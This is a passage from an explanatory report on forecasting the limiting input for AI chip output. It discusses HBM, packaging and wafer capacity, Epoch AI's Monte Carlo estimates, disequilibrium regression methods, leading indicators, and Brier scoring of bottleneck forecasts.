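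- Bernstein and colleagues find that independent suppliers build less capacity than a single owner would. They also find that suppliers less often choose capacities that do not match.

SK Hynix told analysts in July 2026 that it expands on the basis of demand it has already secured and installs equipment in phases, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Rebuts 'AI Investment Slowdown' Concerns*. TrendForce sees a wider shift among memory makers from following prices to building capacity that customers have reserved in advance.

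Announced plans for different inputs are not independent evidence. If packaging companies and memory makers both plan for 50% growth, they may be relying on the same forecast from Nvidia. A delay at one supplier can also lead the others to slow down. When testing the effect of more HBM one year ahead, a forecaster can reasonably hold the limits set by other inputs fixed. Three years ahead, the forecaster should let packaging and logic suppliers respond, or the test will underestimate what more HBM would add.

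### Epoch AI's simulation as a model

Epoch AI estimated component use in 2025 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain numbers. These included yields, wafer prices, packaging capacity, lags and the share of Nvidia's inventory that was for AI chips. Epoch AI gave each one a triangular distribution, defined by a low, a most likely and a high value. Every run calculated how much of the supply the four American designers had used. The published result is the median, with a range that covers 90% of the runs.

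A forecaster can use the same method for a future year, but has to record which ceiling is lowest in each run. The forecaster also has to link the draws as described above, because Epoch drew every number independently.

In about 5% of the runs for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the whole world made. A forecaster could discard impossible runs like these, since at least one of their assumed values must be wrong. The values in the remaining runs would also be sensibly correlated, because the forecaster would keep a high estimate of chip production only in runs with a high estimate of HBM supply or a low memory requirement.

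Epoch AI also checked its results against independent figures:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| CoWoS wafers for Google's TPUs, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |

The gap for Google may be large because JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's wafers, some of which could be for other customers. In another check, Epoch converted Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down of H20s into 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches other reports. These comparisons support Epoch's estimates of how much of each input a chip uses. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would predict a future year, when the largest uncertainty is new capacity.

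### Why not use a regression on past output?

A regression estimates how much output has risen, on average, with the supply of each input. This works poorly when the limiting input changes. If HBM limited output throughout the data, extra logic wafers would appear to have no effect, even if logic could become the next limit. The inputs have also grown together since 2023, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish.

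Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. During a shortage, the quantity sold shows how much sellers could supply, and during a glut it shows how much buyers wanted. Fair and Jaffee (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, pointed out that a researcher therefore cannot treat every sales figure as a measure of both supply and demand. They developed four ways to estimate the two separately and applied them to the housing and mortgage market. Maddala and Nelson (1974), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, set out models with three parts:

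- an equation for demand, D, with a random error;
- an equation for supply, S, with a random error;
- the condition that the quantity sold is the smaller of D and S.

For each observed quantity q, the method adds the probability that demand was q and supply was higher to the probability that supply was q and demand was higher. It then finds the coefficients that make all the observations most likely. The fitted model also gives the probability of a shortage in each period.

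In principle, a forecaster could replace supply and demand in Fair and Jaffee's model with a ceiling for each input, but there is far too little data. They had more than ten years of monthly housing figures, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers eight quarters. If each of four ceilings needed a starting level, a supply effect and an error size, the forecaster would have to estimate twelve unknowns from eight observations.

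Some of these methods also treat a rising price as a sign of shortage, but this sign is unreliable for chips because of contracts and TSMC's pricing policy. Ito (1980), in *Methods of Estimation for Multi-Market Disequilibrium Models*, also notes that earlier methods covered a single market, although a shortage in one market changes what people buy in another. For example, a chip designer who cannot get HBM may order fewer logic wafers, and a model of the wafer market alone would misclassify this as weak demand. Ito's model covers two markets, but an accelerator needs inputs from more than two.

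A regression would also use scarce data to estimate quantities that engineers already know, such as the number of HBM stacks in a chip. The data are more useful for narrowing the ranges of uncertain ones, such as yields.

### Signs to watch one, two and five years ahead

| Time ahead | Most useful indicators | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| One year | HBM contracts, installed tools, yields, stockpiles, sites with power | Allocation between customers, and designs already in testing |
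| Two years | Equipment orders, fab and cleanroom dates, orders for turbines and transformers | Packaging capacity, new chip designs, smaller generators |
| Five years | EUV production, planned fabs, long-term supply contracts | Most designs and factories, export rules, demand |

HBM contracts are among the earliest evidence for the year ahead. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "HBM Volume for Next Year to be Completed"* reports that the company planned to settle the next year's sales by the middle of the current year. Yields can still change the forecast after that. In March 2026 memory makers were struggling to make HBM4 at the speed Nvidia wanted, but by July SK Hynix told analysts that its yield was close to that of an established generation.

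Opening dates need the same lag adjustment as capacity figures. SK hynix has moved the opening of its first cleanroom in Yongin, South Korea, from May 2027 to February 2027. If wafers took five months to become accelerators, as Epoch assumes for China, even wafers started on the opening day would not add to output before July. The company also has to install equipment before it can start wafers, so the earlier opening should matter much more for 2028 than for 2027.

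Capital spending gives a rough signal two or more years ahead. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget to at least $60 billion, from the $52 to $56 billion planned in January, and said that higher spending is associated with more growth in the following years. The budget covers several kinds of factory, so it does not show which input will become more plentiful.

Equipment orders are more specific but still ambiguous. Epoch AI points to Besi, which makes machines that bond one die to another. Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of its sales in early 2025 and 45% by the end of that year. The buyers could be preparing to stack logic dies for AI chips, or they could want the machines for storage memory or phones.

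Few of the factories that will matter in five years are running yet. TweakTown reports that SK Hynix will start building a large DRAM fab in July 2027 and open its first cleanroom in June 2029, too late to add much before 2030. Contracts can show whether customers are committed to buying the output. SK Hynix's long-term agreements usually last five years and, according to Money Today (2026), include purchase commitments and deposits. Even so, suppliers have time to expand whatever is scarce today, so a five-year forecast should spread its probabilities more evenly across the possible limiting inputs than a one-year forecast.

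### Scoring the forecast afterwards

Many published forecasts of bottlenecks are too vague to score. Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects both HBM and advanced packaging to remain constrained until at least 2027. That could be true whether HBM, packaging or even 3 nm wafers limited output. A forecast that can be checked gives the probability that each input will be the limiting one in a particular year, a range for output, and the source that will be used to determine the result.

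The Brier score is a common measure for the probabilities. It is the sum of the squared differences between each input's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the input turned out to be the limit and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The table shows the scores of three forecasts for the invented country.

| Forecast | Score if memory is the limit | Score if packaging or power is | Average score |
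|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 50%, packaging 25%, power 25% | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 25% for each of the four inputs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Memory 100% | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

Memory is the most likely limiting input, but the forecaster who is certain it will be the limit gets the worst average score, worse even than one who gives every input the same probability.

Deciding which input was the limit takes judgement, as the disagreement over 2026 shows. One solution is to appoint judges beforehand and agree on the evidence they will use, such as prices, idle capacity and unmatched parts. If they conclude that there is a 70% chance that memory was the limit and a 30% chance that logic was, the final score can be the average of the scores for the two cases, weighted by those probabilities.

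Forecasts of output need a separate score. Over many forecasts, about 80% of a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the actual output. The central estimates should also be more accurate than a simple trend, such as 2.5-fold yearly growth, which has predicted world output well so far.

Checking each ceiling separately can also show why a forecast got the bottleneck wrong, which the overall score can hide. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* reviews an August 2023 forecast of CoWoS capacity of 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, with little chance of a serious packaging shortage after 2024. The estimates Epoch uses put capacity above that range by the end of 2024, yet packaging was full that winter. The forecast underestimated supply, but it must have underestimated demand by even more.

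To find out why a forecast missed, the forecaster can replace the old model's estimates with the actual figures one at a time and rerun it. If correcting the HBM supply removes most of the error, the HBM estimate was the main cause. If a large gap remains after every supply figure is corrected, the model probably has the wrong chip designs or lacks an input. An annual national forecast can be checked only once a year, so the forecaster can test the model's probabilities sooner by also forecasting separate quarters, companies and inputs.
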